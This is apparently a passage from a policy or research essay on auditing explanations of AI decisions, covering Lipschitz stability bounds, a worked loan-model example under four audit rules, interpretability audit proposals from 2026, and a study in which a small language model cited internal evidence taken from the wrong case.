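Audits in other fields show the risk of leaving such details open. Assurance standards require auditors to base conclusions on sufficient and appropriate evidence, as Yoo (2026) notes in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*. But critics of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act found that formal reports can be weak if nobody has specified the criteria or what counts as relevant evidence.

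### What a Lipschitz bound would buy

A Lipschitz bound would let an auditor calculate how well one explanation holds for similar cases, instead of assuming that it does. Suppose the auditor has tested enough inputs that every possible input x lies within a distance r of some tested input t. If the explanation has a Lipschitz constant of L, then

‖E(x) − E(t)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − t‖ ≤ L · r

With L = 2 and r = 0.1, the auditor knows every untested explanation to within 0.2. If the explanation at a tested input t gives the postcode a score of 0.05, the postcode's score at an untested input x within r of t can be at most 0.25. The main reason also stays the same if its score at t is higher than every other score by more than √2 · 0.2 (about 0.28), because a change of length 0.2 can reduce the gap between two scores by at most that much.

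The difficulty is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature. With one feature, each test covers an interval of length 0.2, so five tests are enough. With two features, each test covers a square with sides of 0.2, so the auditor needs 5 × 5 = 25 tests. With d features, the auditor needs 5^d. No arrangement of the tests can reduce this number, because each test covers only 0.2^d of the space.

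A more stable explanation needs fewer tests. If L is 1 instead of 2, the auditor can double r and still know every explanation to within 0.2, so three tests per feature are enough.

| Features | Tests if L = 2 | Tests if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 243 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | about 3.5 billion |

For a loan model with ten features, halving the Lipschitz constant L reduces the number of explanations to audit from nearly ten million to 59,049, which a computer could manage. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and L = 2, the number of tests has more than 105,000 digits. The argument is not useful for text, because even two texts that differ by one word may have entirely different explanations.

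Income, tax and savings tend to rise together, so real applicants fill only part of the space of possible inputs. If ten features varied in only about three independent ways, something like 5³ = 125 well-chosen tests might be enough. These tests would not cover an attacker's input that resembles no real applicant.

The argument also requires a proven bound L, because an estimate from a search may be too low. Even a proven bound only helps the auditor predict the explanation at x, not check whether it is true. If a provider has altered the model so that its explanations are false in the same way everywhere, the auditor will predict the false explanation very accurately.

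An auditor who can accept some exceptions can test a random sample of cases, and the sample size needed does not depend on how many features the model uses. If 299 randomly drawn cases show no instability, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of cases in the sampled population are unstable. This does not require a Lipschitz bound. A bound is more useful for a single disputed decision, where the auditor needs to know how far the explanation extends to people in nearly the same position and can test inputs close to that person's instead of covering the whole input space.

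### Four rules for one loan model

Suppose a loan model adds 0.4 to the score of anyone who earns at least 30,000 euros. The other features raise or lower the score separately, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. One applicant earns 29,990 euros, scores 0.3 and is refused. An otherwise identical applicant earns 30,010 euros, scores 0.7 and gets the loan.

If the reference applicant earns 40,000 euros, SHAP gives income a score of −0.4 for the first applicant and 0 for the second. These scores are correct, since the first applicant lost exactly 0.4 by earning too little. The provider could instead average the explanation over incomes up to 5,000 euros higher or lower. Income would then score −0.2004 for the first applicant and −0.1996 for the second. Averaging would therefore roughly halve the score for the real reason the first applicant was refused, and wrongly indicate that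 the successful applicant also lost almost 0.2 because of income.

The table shows how the two explanations would do under four possible rules. The numerical limits are only for illustration.

| Rule | SHAP | Averaged explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change at most 5 times the change in income (in thousands of euros) | fails (20) | passes (0.04) |
| Change between 0.5 and 2 times the change in the model's score | passes (1) | fails (0.002) |
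| Report the change, with no limit | reports 0.4 | reports 0.0008 |
| Investigate any change above 0.1 | investigation | no investigation |

The fixed Lipschitz bound rejects the true explanation and accepts the false one. Raising the limit would not help, because no finite limit allows a jump. The provider could also pass the test by recording income in euros. A fixed bound works best when the model's score has no jumps, the auditor has set the units, and the provider can prove the Lipschitz constant. The auditor can then check the result easily and extend each explanation to nearby cases.

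A lender could also satisfy the fixed bound honestly, by replacing the jump with a gradual rise in the score between 29,000 and 31,000 euros. The SHAP value for income would then change by 0.2 per thousand euros. The first applicant would score 0.498 and the second 0.502, so both would get the same decisions as before, and those decisions would still depend on a 20-euro difference in income.

Bounding the explanation's change relative to the model's change handles this example much better, because the lower limit rules out the averaged explanation. But this bound doesn't assess the model itself, so an arbitrary income threshold passes as easily as a justified one. If the bound uses the model's score, it also rejects true explanations for two applicants who have the same score for different reasons. If it uses the model's activations, the provider can choose a layer whose activations change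 enough to permit an erratic explanation.

A duty to report stability without setting a limit on it suits current research, which offers little basis for any particular number. However, nobody would have to act on the report, and the provider could choose a flattering statistic. Suppose the test raises every applicant's income by 500 euros, which moves 1 percent of applicants across the threshold. The average change in the explanation is 0.004 and the largest is 0.4. If the provider reported only the average, the explanation would look almost perfectly stable. The duty would therefore have to require both figures, along with the units, the size of the input change, the random seeds and the number of trials.

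Under the fourth rule, instability is a possible defect that the provider must explain. In this case, the provider would query the model at both incomes and confirm that the score itself jumps. If the lender has a written minimum income of 30,000 euros, the refusal notice can state it. If the jump comes from training records in which clerks rounded many incomes to 30,000, the lender has no good reason to treat the two applicants differently and should correct the model. The other three rules do not distinguish between these two situations.

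Investigations take time, and the rule still needs a limit that determines when one must start. A provider could avoid reaching that limit by submitting the averaged explanation, so a sharp change in the model's score should also trigger an investigation. In this example, a 20-euro change would trigger one because it moved the score by 0.4. The provider could also invent a policy afterwards to justify the threshold, which is a good reason to accept only documents dated before the test. The audit could still miss a model altered to give the same false explanation for everyone if its score changed gradually.

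### Worst-case and average-case tests

Each of these rules also has to specify which input changes count. The choice between worst-case and average-case tests should depend mainly on who selects the inputs and who would be harmed by an error.

| Use of the explanation | Who chooses the inputs | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on a model in use | possibly an attacker | worst case, by search |
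| Evidence from cases the provider selected | the provider | worst case, by search |
| Reasons for refusing a loan | each applicant | worst case among realistic changes |
| Review of randomly drawn cases | the auditor | average, and the share of large changes |
| Comparison of explanation methods | the auditor | average |

For refusal notices, a search over all possible inputs is too strict, because few applicants would look for a combination of features that disturbs their explanation, but an average is too lenient, because each refused person depends on one explanation. If a lender refuses a million people and 1 percent receive unstable reasons, 10,000 people may try to fix the wrong problem. For a model with ten features, the auditor could raise and lower each feature of an applicant's file by a realistic amount and record the largest change in the explanation. This takes only 20 new explanations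 per applicant, but it would miss instability that appears only when several features change together.

### Proposals for auditable interpretability

Several proposals from 2026 would make claims about a model's internals easier to check, but they do not set a limit on instability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. An auditor who read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

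Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers keep posting replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. A tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a dictionary feature turned out to be unreliable, an auditor could use this record to find every conclusion that relied on it.

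Some of their example guidelines are stability tests. Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt's run into another's to see what that part does. They advise repeating it with several sets of prompts and recording how the result varies. For dictionary features, they advise checking how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, and intervening on the model to test whether another feature has taken its place. They also recommend running methods on random models and reporting unfavourable cases.

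They want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. In their view, nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. This approach is closer to a duty to report than to a fixed bound. Barez and colleagues also propose a common framework for evaluating claims about model internals. Mahale's filability criterion would also require different defensible methods to lead to the same claim, which none of the four rules for the loan model covers.

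*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a legal structure for the use of AI by US government agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of every AI system it uses in an administrative action. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

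Stability results would belong in such a dossier, and comparing explanations before and after an update might help show whether the system now applies a different rule. But Caputo treats direct verification through interpretability as speculative and keeps it separate from the main proposal, which seems wise while so many explanations depend on wording, random seeds and settings. The content of the audit standard also matters more when courts defer to audits, because they are then less likely to notice that an audit's explanations are unstable.

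### Evidence from the wrong case

Internal evidence can be well organised and still not support the conclusion it is cited for. Yoo tested this with 60 passages from laws and other policy documents. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote an audit report on each passage, identifying the main issues and citing evidence for its findings. In some conditions, the evidence included readings from inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. These readings included labelled dictionary features and lists of the words that intermediate layers pointed towards.

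Yoo generated 600 reports under ten conditions. In one condition, the package had the usual format but, without the report writer's knowledge, its internal evidence came from a different passage. Reviewers scored the reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. The surface evidence in the table consists of sentences selected from the passage, with notes. Grounding measures whether the report ties its claims to the text of the passage. Misuse measures reliance on irrelevant or overinterpreted internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

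| Evidence in the package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal only | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Their conclusions were mostly correct, but the evidence they cited was unrelated to the passage. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. The report writer cited 93 percent of the available dictionary features when they came from the right passage and 96 percent when they came from the wrong one, so the number of citations does not indicate how well the evidence supports a report.

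In one case, the passage covered confidentiality rules for Chinese regulators and a way for people to file complaints. The report based on the wrong evidence was partly correct, but it cited internal features about transparency. Such broad labels can seem relevant to almost any regulation.

The report writer could reach correct conclusions because it also had the passage. An auditor checking whether a model is concealing something has no such text, so evidence from the wrong case might do more harm. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake, and a larger model might make it less often. Adding internal evidence to surface evidence made reports slightly more useful, with higher scores in 17 of 60 cases and lower scores in three. But the combined package had about seven times as many items as the surface package, so the gain may have come from the amount of evidence.

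An audit could include the same control. The auditor would first reword the input to see whether a finding persists, then replace the internal evidence with evidence from another case and have someone who doesn't know about the replacement repeat the analysis. If the finding and the confidence in it stay the same, the internal evidence did not contribute to it. Such a finding would appear perfectly stable in a test that only reworded the input.

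Yoo also used activation patching to look for the part of Gemma that distinguishes obligations from other kinds of legal statement. With one prompt, layers 7 and 8 passed the test at the final token. When Yoo swapped the order of the possible answers, layer 10 passed as well, and with a different framing of the prompt, no layer passed. An audit report that located this ability in layers 7 and 8 would need to state the exact prompt and disclose that no layer passed with the other framing.
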